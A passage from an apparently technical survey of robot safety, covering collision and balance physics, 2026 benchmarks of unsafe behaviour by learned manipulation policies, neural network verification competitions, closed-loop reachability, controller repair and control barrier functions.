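How much energy the cup arm delivers depends on the masses. In a free collision at speed $v$, the energy that goes into the spring is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H},$$

where $m_H$ is the mass of the body part and $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass, which the specification takes as half the arm's moving mass plus the load. Suppose the moving parts weigh 16 kg and the full cup 0.4 kg, so $m_R = 8.4$ kg. A hand counts as 0.6 kg. Then $\mu = 0.56$ kg, the energy at 1 m/s is 0.28 J, and the force is about 205 N, which is acceptable for a hand that can recoil.

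If the hand is against the back of the shelf, it can't recoil, so all 4.2 J of the arm's motion goes into it and the formula gives almost 800 N. A linear spring is a crude model of a hand under that much force, but no refinement will bring the figure near the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. To stay within that limit, this arm would have to arrive at 0.18 m/s or less, and even that figure ignores any push from the motors after contact. The safe speed near the shelf therefore depends on whether the hand could get trapped there, which a rule about distance alone does not capture. SARA shield, described in the section on shields, enforces contact limits of this kind while the robot moves.

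### Stability: the load and the robot

For an arm bolted to a bench, stability rules concern the objects it holds and puts down. Fan and colleagues use the rule $\Box(\text{in transport} \to \text{tilt} < 15°)$, which limits an object's tilt only after the gripper has lifted it. *SafeStage* checks whether objects stay in place at the end of the task. When the goal is met, its simulator freezes the robot and runs for five more seconds, because an orange released from too high can register as "on the plate" and then bounce off.

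A walking robot that carries the cup to the shelf can itself fall over. The standard test for this uses the *capture point*, which Jerry Pratt and colleagues introduced in 2006: the spot on the floor where the robot would have to put its weight to come to a stop. The derivation treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $z$, with position $x$ and speed $v$. If its weight presses on the floor at a point $p$, gravity accelerates the mass away from that point:

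$$\dot v = \frac{g}{z}(x - p).$$

Define the capture point as

$$\xi = x + \frac{v}{\sqrt{g/z}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \dot\xi = \sqrt{g/z}\;(\xi - p).$$

If the robot places $p$ at the capture point $\xi$, the capture point stops moving and the mass comes to rest above it. Since $p$ has to lie under a foot, a robot whose capture point lies beyond its toes can't stop without taking a step.

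If a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m high and moving forward at 0.8 m/s, then $\sqrt{9.81/0.9} \approx 3.3$ per second, and the capture point lies $0.8/3.3 \approx 0.24$ m ahead of the centre of mass. If the foot reaches only 0.15 m ahead, the robot has to step. The rule for standing still, $\Box(\xi \le 0.15)$ with $\xi$ measured from the centre of mass, has a robustness of about −0.09 m at this moment. The robot could stop without stepping only at speeds up to $0.15 \times 3.3$, or about 0.5 m/s.

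Even if the robot has all its weight on its toes, the distance from the foot to the capture point beyond it grows by about 39% every tenth of a second, from 9 centimetres to nearly 13 between one check and the next. Freezing the joints is a reasonable emergency stop for the bench arm, but it would topple this robot.

The model assumes a level floor, good grip and a body that does not rotate. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the disturbance a robot can recover from when it swings its arms, and overestimates it when the floor is wet.

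### How often policies break the rules

Four benchmarks published in 2026 score learned manipulation policies against formal or programmed safety rules. All four use simulators for their main results.

| | What they tested | Rules | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 24 policies on existing tabletop and kitchen tasks, 22,500 runs | Eight STL limits on force, displacement, tilt, slip, torque and self-collision | About 20% of successful tabletop runs on average; 38–56% of successful kitchen runs |
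| Huang and colleagues | Seven policies on 90 existing tasks, 50 runs per task | Ten LTL$_f$ templates in eight categories | 29–42% of all kitchen runs; 3–27% of all tabletop runs |
| Peng and colleagues | Four fine-tuned and three off-the-shelf policies on 200 new tasks, each in five variants | LTL$_f$ rules on dropping, toppling, spilling and order | 6–21% of the fine-tuned policies' successful runs |
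| *SafeStage* | Four policies on 97 new tasks, 30 runs per task and prompt | One programmed check per task | 71% of successful runs |

The benchmarks' designs explain much of the spread from 6% to 71%. Every task in *SafeStage* has an obvious but unsafe way to reach the goal. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can, so a policy that moves the can first knocks the bottle over. Policies committed violations in about 87% of their successful runs on tasks like this, where something in the scene has to be made safe first, and in about half of their successful runs on tasks where the hazard lay along the route. These rates measure how policies handle such hazards and give little indication of how often the hazards occur in kitchens.

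Fan and colleagues scored rule violations on existing benchmark tasks without changing the tasks, so their results better reflect ordinary benchmark work. They evaluated 27 pairings of a policy with a benchmark, 18 on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and nine on the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365. On LIBERO, fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their runs, but each broke a rule in 18 to 28% of runs. The safest of these, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of runs and broke a rule in 18%. Most violations were contacts above 200 N or bystander objects pushed more than 5 millimetres.

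In the kitchens, there is little sign that more capable policies behave more safely. Among five policies that Fan and colleagues tested on the same starting scenes, success rose from 43% for the weakest to 82% for the strongest, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, while the share of safe runs stayed between 49 and 52%. Nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe, so the strongest policy produced more unsafe successes. Huang and colleagues found that on LIBERO the more successful policies committed fewer violations per occasion, with a correlation of −0.99. In the kitchens the correlation was +0.66, which they take as a sign that greater capability does not always bring greater safety. But that figure comes from only five policies and is not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that no relation has been demonstrated.

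A policy's failed runs still tend to be less safe than its successful ones. Huang and colleagues report that failed runs had between 1.7 and 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones. Across 18,000 of the runs that Fan and colleagues scored, 58% of failed runs broke a rule, compared with 22% of successful runs. An arm that is struggling with the task also tends to bump into things. Making a policy fail less often should therefore reduce violations somewhat, but the kitchen results suggest that other sources of violations remain.

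The task itself may be one of those sources. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues looked at the policy with the lowest rate of unsafe successes. On 26 tasks, even that policy had some unsafe successes. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. That may be because the task can't be done in the simulator without a hard contact, or because the limit is wrong for it, and the count alone can't distinguish the two.

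To find out how much of a low violation rate comes from inactivity, Peng and colleagues record whether the arm ever touches an object that matters to the task, which they call engagement. The rate of unsafe runs then splits into two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

The off-the-shelf policies broke no rules in 78 to 83% of runs, but they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks, and in half to four-fifths of the safe runs the arm never touched anything relevant. Off the shelf, $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, engaged in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, it engaged in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 18% of all runs. The overall rate changed little because the policy engaged more often, even though it was far safer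 when it did. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, the overall rate more than doubled after fine-tuning, from 17 to 37%, even though the rate per engaged run fell.

### Asking the policy to be careful

A VLA takes written instructions, so the simplest safety measure is to add a sentence asking it to be careful. Two of the benchmarks tested this, and it helped very little.

*SafeStage* compared three prompts. With the bare task instruction, the four policies completed the task in 33.7% of runs and did so safely in 9.8% of runs. Adding a general request to work safely left these figures almost unchanged, at 33.7% and 10.1%. The third prompt named the hazard, for example that the can supports a bottle and that the robot must move the bottle first. With this prompt, success fell to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%.

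Huang and colleagues found the same kind of tradeoff in an exploratory test on a version of GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. A short safety prompt lowered the share of runs with a violation from 71.8% to 69.4%, but it also lowered the success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%. A long prompt that listed eight kinds of hazard lowered the share of runs with a violation to 65.1%, but its main effect was to make the policy inactive, and the policy completed only 6.9% of its tasks.

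A likely reason is that these policies learned from short instructions such as "put the cup on the shelf", and a paragraph of warnings is unlike anything in their training data. Peng and colleagues found that replacing verbs and prepositions with synonyms nearly eliminated SmolVLA's safe successes.

In another experiment, the policies were given the rule during training as well as in use, which avoids a mismatch between the two. In tasks where the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, stating the rule in plain English raised the share of engaged runs without a violation by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three policies tested. In tasks with stacked tableware, it lowered that share by 7 or 8 points for two policies and raised it slightly for the third. Writing the rule as a logical formula instead gave smaller gains in the jar tasks and mixed results in the tableware tasks.

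Training on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour looks more promising. Fan and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ 1,600 times on one LIBERO suite, scored the runs, and built 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same state and reached the goal but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe run in each pair raised the share of safe runs from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three repetitions, and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. The policy had started at 99.5% success, so training on success alone would have had almost no failures to correct. The test covered only one suite and used the same rules for training and scoring, so it does not show that the policy became safer in ways the rules do not detect.

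### The thresholds are the authors' choices

These violation rates arguably reflect the limits the researchers chose as much as the policies' behaviour. Physics doesn't set the boundary between a touch and a push at 5 millimetres, or the angle at which a cup spills at 15°. The spill angle depends on how full the cup is, from less than 10° when it is brimming to more than 30° when it is nearly empty.

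The force limit is the most debatable of the benchmark's limits. Fan and colleagues took 200 N as a stand-in for the limits in ISO/TS 15066, but those protect human tissue, and the benchmark's scenes contain no people. The number is close to arbitrary for objects, since a steel counter can withstand far more force and a wine glass far less. It would not protect a person either, because it exceeds the limit for trapped contact on most parts of the body. The paper calls its limits proxies and says they do not amount to certification.

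To see how much depends on the numbers, Fan and colleagues scored the same runs again with different limits. The averages over all policies moved a good deal:

| Limits | Safe tabletop runs | Safe kitchen runs | Unsafe share of kitchen successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 78% | 49% | 46% |
| Force limit 100 N | 61% | 26% | 71% |
| Force limit 500 N | 87% | 77% | 26% |
| Displacement limit 50 mm instead of 5 | 85% | 49% | 46% |
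| Tilt limit 30° instead of 15° | 79% | 53% | 41% |
| All limits relaxed | 95% | 82% | 19% |

The finding that half of all kitchen runs are unsafe therefore depends on the 200-newton limit. The weaker claim, that a run can succeed and still break a rule, depends less on where the limits are set. Even with every limit relaxed, which allows a bystander object to slide 5 centimetres, about one in five successful kitchen runs broke a rule.

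The paper argues that comparisons between policies are more stable than the rates. It measures this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Over six moderate changes to the limits, the average correlation was 0.84. This somewhat overstates the stability, because in 33 of the 90 comparisons the change of limit affected no scores, so the rankings agreed automatically. Without those, the average is 0.75. Changing the force limit altered the rankings most. Halving it lowered the correlation for safety to 0.55, and raising it to 500 N changed which policy ranked safest in all five groups of tasks, if a tie for first place counts as a change. The ranking is therefore not reliable enough for choosing between two policies with similar scores.

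In a typical tabletop violation, the force exceeded the limit for a single control step, a twentieth of a second. The simulator computes contacts once per step, so the peak force in such a brief violation is partly an artifact of the software. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above 200 N for two steps, 64% of the tabletop force violations and 30% of the kitchen ones disappeared. The share of runs counted as unsafe fell from 18–28% to 10–22% for the fifteen best tabletop policies, and from 38–56% to 26–46% for successful kitchen runs.

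The cup arm's checker can also miss short force spikes. It reads the sensors every tenth of a second, so it would miss half of all spikes that last a twentieth of a second. A rule on peak force needs either a sensor that records the peak or a speed limit that prevents the spike.

To test its scoring program, *SafeStage* had reviewers watch videos of 240 runs and judge each one safe or unsafe without seeing the program's result. The reviewers agreed with 96% of the violations the program reported, and the program caught 99% of the violations they saw. This is good evidence that the checks match what a person would call unsafe, but weaker evidence for brief or gentle contacts, which the reviewers could easily have missed on video too.

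### What the rules leave out

None of the four benchmarks has a rule about people, and none of the results cover the cup arm's distance rule, which most people would ask for first. Fan and colleagues say that human proximity, heat damage and real spills would need further signals and rules. They use a tilt limit as a proxy for spilling, so a cup that stays upright while the arm jerks it sideways passes even if the coffee spills.

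The other rule sets cover some of these gaps. Peng and colleagues simulate liquid in 26 of their tasks and forbid spilling it. Huang and colleagues check whether poured liquid ends up in the right container and whether an arm that has touched raw food then touches clean dishes. For heat, Fan and colleagues point to OopsieVerse, another 2026 benchmark, which calculates damage to each object from temperature changes, contact forces and liquid. Using all of these together would cover more hazards, but the tests would still not include a person in the room.

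A rule can also have no effect in practice. Two of Fan and colleagues' eight rules, on joint torque and on a slipping grasp, registered no violations in 22,500 runs. The torque rule caps every joint at 87 newton-metres, which is the rating of the large joints near the base. The small wrist joints are rated at 12, so a wrist could run at seven times its rating without breaking the rule. Exemptions leave further gaps. For tasks that require tilting, such as sliding a bottle into a wine rack, the software drops the tilt rule for the whole run, even while the arm carries the bottle upright across the room.

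All the simulated scores also depend on information that a real robot doesn't have, because the scoring programs read the exact position of every object and the force of every contact from the simulator. *SafeStage* registers contacts from a tenth of a newton, a rule that an arm without touch sensors along its links can't apply. Fan and colleagues register displacements of 5 millimetres, which a robot can't do with a camera that is a centimetre off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who moves their rules to hardware must measure how much worse the monitors perform when the robot's estimates are wrong.

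Two small trials give a first idea of how the results carry over to physical arms. Fan and colleagues scored two of their rules from video on a low-cost arm and found 4 unsafe runs among 26 successful ones. Peng and colleagues ran twelve matched combinations of policy, task and condition, each 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real Franka arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations. The policies made the same kinds of mistake on the real arm, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer, but the simulated frequency did not predict the real one. Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement, since the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones. A human operator also had to judge the physical runs, because the monitors could read only simulator state.

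## Proving properties of a neural network and of the loop it controls

An offline verifier covers a whole range of inputs at once, unlike the test runs in the benchmarks. Such tools now work well on small and medium-sized networks. But a proof about a robot also needs a model of how the robot moves, and researchers attempt such proofs for systems far simpler than the cup arm.

### Bounding the output of a small network

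The usual method is bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. A toy network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how it works:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so this network computes the absolute value of $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1.

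Suppose a verifier has to prove that $y \le 1.5$. The simplest kind computes an interval for each neuron. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so both ReLUs lie in $[0, 1]$ and their sum, $y$, lies in $[0, 2]$. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input, and $y$ could reach 2 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at the same time.

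Splitting the range at $x = 0$ solves the problem. The second neuron is always zero on $[0, 1]$ and the first is always zero on $[-1, 0]$, so $y$ lies in $[0, 1]$ on both halves. The claim therefore holds on the whole range.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

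For the toy network, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. The $x$ terms cancel, so the lines add up to 1, which proves the claim in one pass. CROWN carries such lines through a whole network, and α-CROWN also searches for the slopes $\alpha$ that give the tightest bounds.

These lines are not always tight enough to prove a true property. The network $w = \text{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(2x)$ outputs 0 for every $x$, but on $[-1, 1]$ the best upper bound from the lines is 0.5, so a verifier that uses only lines can't prove that $w \le 0.1$. If the verifier splits the interval at zero, each ReLU is a straight line on each half, and the bound becomes exact.

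*Branch-and-bound* automates the splitting. The program first looks for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes bounds. If the bounds don't settle the claim, it splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part until it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the range of an input, which works well when there are few inputs, or split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative.

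Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is linear and the bounds are exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks given unlimited time. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ possible sign patterns, or about $10^{90}$. The method is practical because most neurons keep the same sign over a small range of inputs.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems, 3,373 of them in the regular track. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about its outputs for a range of inputs, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

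α,β-CROWN, which combines the linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, won with 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track and settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 2,279. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 1,814. α,β-CROWN also came first in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

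Four of the benchmarks come from control problems:

| Benchmark | Task of the network | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Advise an aircraft which way to turn | 5 inputs, 13,000 parameters | All 186 settled: 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| cersyve | Certify that a controller stays safe | 2–6 inputs, 1,000–4,000 parameters | All 12 settled: 6 proved, 6 refuted |
| lsnc_relu | Keep a simulated quadrotor stable | 6 inputs, 275 parameters | All 80 settled: 68 proved, 12 refuted |
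| linearizenn | Steer a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4 inputs, 203,000 parameters | All 60 settled: 59 proved, 1 refuted |

The aircraft networks in acasxu are those from the 2017 proofs mentioned in the first section. Some of those proofs took days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, shows how much splitting contributes. It proved 54 of the 139 true claims in acasxu and none of the six in cersyve. But it proved 120 of 121 on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so CROWN and α-CROWN are enough for some claims.

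The cersyve and lsnc_relu problems are closer to a proof about a robot because their networks include the system's motion as well as its controller. They test the barrier and Lyapunov conditions explained in the next section. In lsnc_relu, however, the motion model is a small neural network trained to approximate a quadrotor. The 68 proofs are about this approximation, and they would apply to a quadrotor only if the approximation's error were bounded separately.

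The significance of these results depends as much on the range of inputs covered as on the size of the network. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it, but in some of those claims only a single pixel varies. On MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the best tools proved 93 of 100 claims that a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on the cup arm's wrist would move 10,000 times as far between two checks.

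### Wrong answers

The organisers counted answers from eight of the 13 tools as incorrect, a category that includes claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10, while Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. α,β-CROWN had one, on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. The penalty for it put α,β-CROWN behind Vibecheck on that benchmark, although it gave 59 correct answers to Vibecheck's 53.

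A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool still gains on average by guessing if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. SobolBox works roughly this way. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The tool still earned full points for 115 claims in acasxu because they happened to be true.

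False proofs can also go undetected. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most claims for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT came tenth overall and proved far fewer claims than the leaders on other image benchmarks. Its score on the vision transformers could mean that its method suits this kind of network or that some of its 77 extra proofs are wrong.

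Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring each tool to output its proof. A separate program could then check the proof, and users would no longer have to trust the verifier. Until then, engineers who rely on a "proved" verdict for a robot would be wise to confirm it with a second, independently written tool.

### Rounding

The networks that Szász and colleagues built to exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic follow earlier work. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that a supposedly complete verifier missed. The same year, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that a complete verifier can also be wrong about a network nobody has tampered with. They searched for images on which the verifier claimed an ordinary trained image classifier was robust, but on which a change within the range the proof covered could fool the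 running network.

Jia and Rinard's examples depend on inputs very close to the edge of what the verifier can prove, where a tiny rounding error changes the result. This suggests that engineers can guard against such errors by requiring a margin in every proof. The toy network, for example, has a proved maximum of 1 and a limit of 1.5, so rounding errors of around one part in ten million can't matter. This defence works only if someone has bounded the rounding error of the whole network, including any very large weights that would magnify it. Some verifiers instead round every bound outwards. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under rounding, but only when it runs on a CPU, not a GPU.

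Rounding also makes it hard to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted one if it satisfied the problem's constraints to within a small tolerance. For example, the toy network's output is at most 1 for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. A tolerance of 0.0001 on the input enlarges that range, so a tool could submit $x = 1.00005$, which gives $y = 1.00005$ and appears to refute the bound. Another tool that had correctly proved the bound would then risk a penalty.

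In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to obey its limits exactly. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program and compared the outputs with the claim. If an output violated the claim only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the standard program rounds too. A robot running the same network on another chip may get a slightly different output in borderline cases.

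### Why the network is only half of the robot

Suppose a verifier proves that the cup policy always commands full braking when a person's hand is within 15 centimetres of the arm. The proof is correct and free of rounding errors. The policy chooses a new command ten times a second, and the arm is moving at 1 m/s when the gap is 16 centimetres. The proved rule doesn't apply yet, so the policy may keep the arm moving at that speed. If it does, the gap is 6 centimetres at the next decision. The policy then brakes, as proved, but the arm needs 10 centimetres to stop and hits the hand.

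The network behaved as verified. The mistake is in the rule, and finding it requires knowing the speed, the braking distance and the time between decisions, none of which appear in the network.

*Closed-loop reachability* includes them. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, such as a box of positions and speeds, and repeats four steps:

1. Use bound propagation to enclose every action that the policy could choose from those states.
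2. Use the motion model to enclose every state the robot could reach by the next decision.
3. Enclose every state that it could pass through on the way.
4. Compare those states with the unsafe ones, and start again from the states at the next decision.

If none of the enclosures contains an unsafe state, the system as modelled is safe over the period covered. The third step addresses the gap between checks described in the second section, because the path that the verifier examines includes any post between two decision points. If the set at one decision lies inside the states already examined for earlier decisions, the system cannot reach any unexamined states afterwards, so the proof holds for all time.

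### How the enclosures grow

Every step encloses the true set in a slightly larger one, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose the hand hovers near its target with a position error $e$ of at most 1 centimetre. The policy commands a speed of $-5e$ per second, always towards the target, and holds it for a tenth of a second. Then

$$e' = e + 0.1 \times (-5e) = 0.5\,e,$$

so the error halves with every decision. But a verifier that tracks only intervals has a problem. For an error of at most $r$, it finds that the command moves the hand by up to $0.5r$ in either direction. It has lost the information that the movement always opposes the error, so it adds the two and gets $1.5r$.

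If the verifier keeps the relation between error and command as a straight line, it retains the cancellation. A straight line would not fit a real network perfectly, so suppose the command may deviate from it by up to 2 centimetres per second. Each step then halves the error and adds at most 0.2 centimetres.

| Largest error after each decision (cm) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
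| True | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Intervals only | 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | 7.59 |
| Linear relation kept | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

If a bottle stands 5 centimetres from the target, the interval method can't rule out a collision after the fourth decision, although the hand is less than a millimetre from the target by then. The linear method shows that the reachable set has shrunk into the starting box after a single decision, so the box is an invariant set and the hand never leaves it.

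Practical tools keep such relations in more elaborate forms, including polynomials with an error term. They can also split the starting set into smaller boxes, as branch-and-bound does, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes for four variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables for the angles and speeds alone, which gives $10^{14}$ boxes, and modelling the cup or the person would add more variables.

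### The size of the systems

A separate annual event, ARCH-COMP, compares tools for closed-loop proofs. For its 2026 edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 problems, the same ones as the year before. The organisers don't rank the tools, because each has strengths that suit different problems. These four problems give an idea of the scale:

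| Problem | State variables | Controller | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | Five layers of 20 neurons | 50 in 5 seconds |
| Steady a cart by turning a weight inside it | 4 | Three hidden layers, with 20 neurons each in two of the three versions | 20 in 20 seconds, or 10 in 5 seconds |
| Steer a simple car to a target | 4 | One layer of 500 neurons | 50 in 10 seconds |
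| Avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending | 3, plus the previous advice | Nine networks with five layers of 20 neurons each | One a second |

The starting sets are narrow too. In the first problem, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 m/s, and the car in front always brakes the same way. A proof for the cup arm would need similar assumptions about how the person moves, but a person's hand doesn't follow an equation.

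How a tool models the controller's timing can also change what its proof covers. Three of the tools model a controller that holds each command until the next decision, as robots do. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update their commands continuously, so it analyses a slightly different system from the one in the problem.

The steering controller has about 3,500 parameters. A vision-language-action policy with 7 billion parameters has about two million times as many. It is also about 50 times the size of the largest network in VNN-COMP, where the tools had to analyse only one decision at a time.

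Better hardware might close part of that gap, but camera images are a harder problem. Reachability analysis requires the set of observations that each state can produce. A simple formula gives this set for a joint sensor, but for a camera the set must include every image the kitchen could produce with the arm in a given range of positions. The taxiing problem in VNN-COMP avoids this by putting a second network in front of the controller, which generates a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variation in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of every pixel of the image. The resulting proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not cover glare on a lens or a person in a sleeve the colour of the shelf.

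A closed-loop proof of a whole vision-language-action policy is currently infeasible. Engineers could still use these methods on a smaller part of the robot, such as a simple controller that reads a few measured distances and takes over near people.

### Repairing a controller that fails

When a closed-loop proof fails, the verifier has found where its enclosure touches an unsafe state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses that information to change the controller. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each cell. Training can produce such controllers, and ReachECO repairs them by changing the action assigned to some cells.

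In the braking example, no action prevents the collision at full speed with a gap of 6 centimetres, so the repair has to change an earlier action. ReachECO would go back one decision, to the gap of 16 centimetres, and try other actions. Braking there stops the hand with 6 centimetres to spare, so ReachECO would assign that action to the cell for that state. If going back one step isn't enough, the program goes back further, and each time it requires a safe continuation that is one step longer.

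Repairs can conflict, because two dangerous situations may pass through the same cell and need different actions there. A constraint solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, favoring small changes to the original controller. The program then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest point the change affects, since a repair may send the robot into new states.

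The team proves that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the period analysed, or for all time if the reachable set has stopped growing. ReachECO returns UNKNOWN when it has gone back to the starting states and either found no safe continuation from one of them or found that the requirements there contradict each other. A safe controller may still exist in that case, because the enclosures may be too loose or the program may not have tried the right actions. The method is complete relative to its enclosures if it searches every available action, but Kresse and colleagues call that largely aspirational because there can be too many actions to try.

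They tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car must not hit a slower one in front. Given only the definition of a collision, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for all time. When the team also supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, each repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour. Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures, with the same information, changed about 97%. The repaired controllers also earned more reward than the originals on this task.

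In another task, a simulated car had completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, yet the verifier could not certify its controller. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The repair doesn't show whether the original controller had a rare fault that the tests missed or was safe all along, with enclosures too loose to prove it. A rare fault is possible because 1,000 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

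The proof depends on formulas that bound the car's motion between decisions. Kresse and colleagues derived these separately for each task, at first with the help of generative AI tools, and then checked them. An error in a formula could invalidate a certificate without causing a visible failure. All three tasks have few state variables, and the team considers higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

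## Barrier and Lyapunov functions as certificates

Closed-loop reachability follows a set of states forward in time, and its enclosures tend to grow at every step. A certificate proves a property of every run, for all time, without following any of them. It is a function that assigns a number to each state, chosen so that the property follows from an inequality about individual states. Control engineers mainly use barrier functions, which prove that the robot stays out of unsafe states, and Lyapunov functions, which prove that it settles at a target.

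### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ has to be negative in every unsafe state. The states with $h \ge 0$ form the certified safe set, which may leave out some harmless states. In each state of that set, the robot must also have some allowed action that keeps $h$ from falling faster than a set rate:

$$\max_{u \in U}\ \dot h(x, u) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x), \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\dot h(x,u)$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$, according to the motion model, and $U$ contains the actions the motors can carry out. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version, in which another strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h = 0$ can replace $\gamma h$. In both versions, $h$ can fall quickly while it is large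 but cannot fall once it reaches zero.

Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the inequality. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t} h\big) = e^{\gamma t}\big(\dot h + \gamma h\big) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t} h(0).$$

If a run starts with $h \ge 0$, the value of $h$ therefore never becomes negative, however long the run lasts, so the certified set is invariant.

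The definition guarantees only that a safe action exists, and a policy may choose a different one. Engineers can either prove that the policy's action satisfies the inequality in every state, or add a shield that enforces the inequality by changing the policy's action as little as possible. The shield requires $h$ and the motion model but not the network's internals, so it is the only realistic option for a policy with billions of parameters.

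### The braking arm

Suppose the cup arm's hand moves straight towards a motionless person. The state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, with $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, and the arm can brake at $a = 5$ m/s². The distance alone would not work as $h$. It shrinks at the rate $v$ whatever the motors do at that moment, so at 1 m/s and a distance of 1 centimetre it is still positive although no action can prevent the collision. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this:

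$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad \dot h = -v\Big(1 + \frac{u}{a}\Big).$$

Full braking, $u = -a$, gives $\dot h = 0$. The inequality therefore holds wherever $h \ge 0$, so $h$ is a valid control barrier function. It certifies that the moving hand never hits the person. To also certify the 5-centimetre distance rule, an engineer would subtract another 0.05 from $h$.

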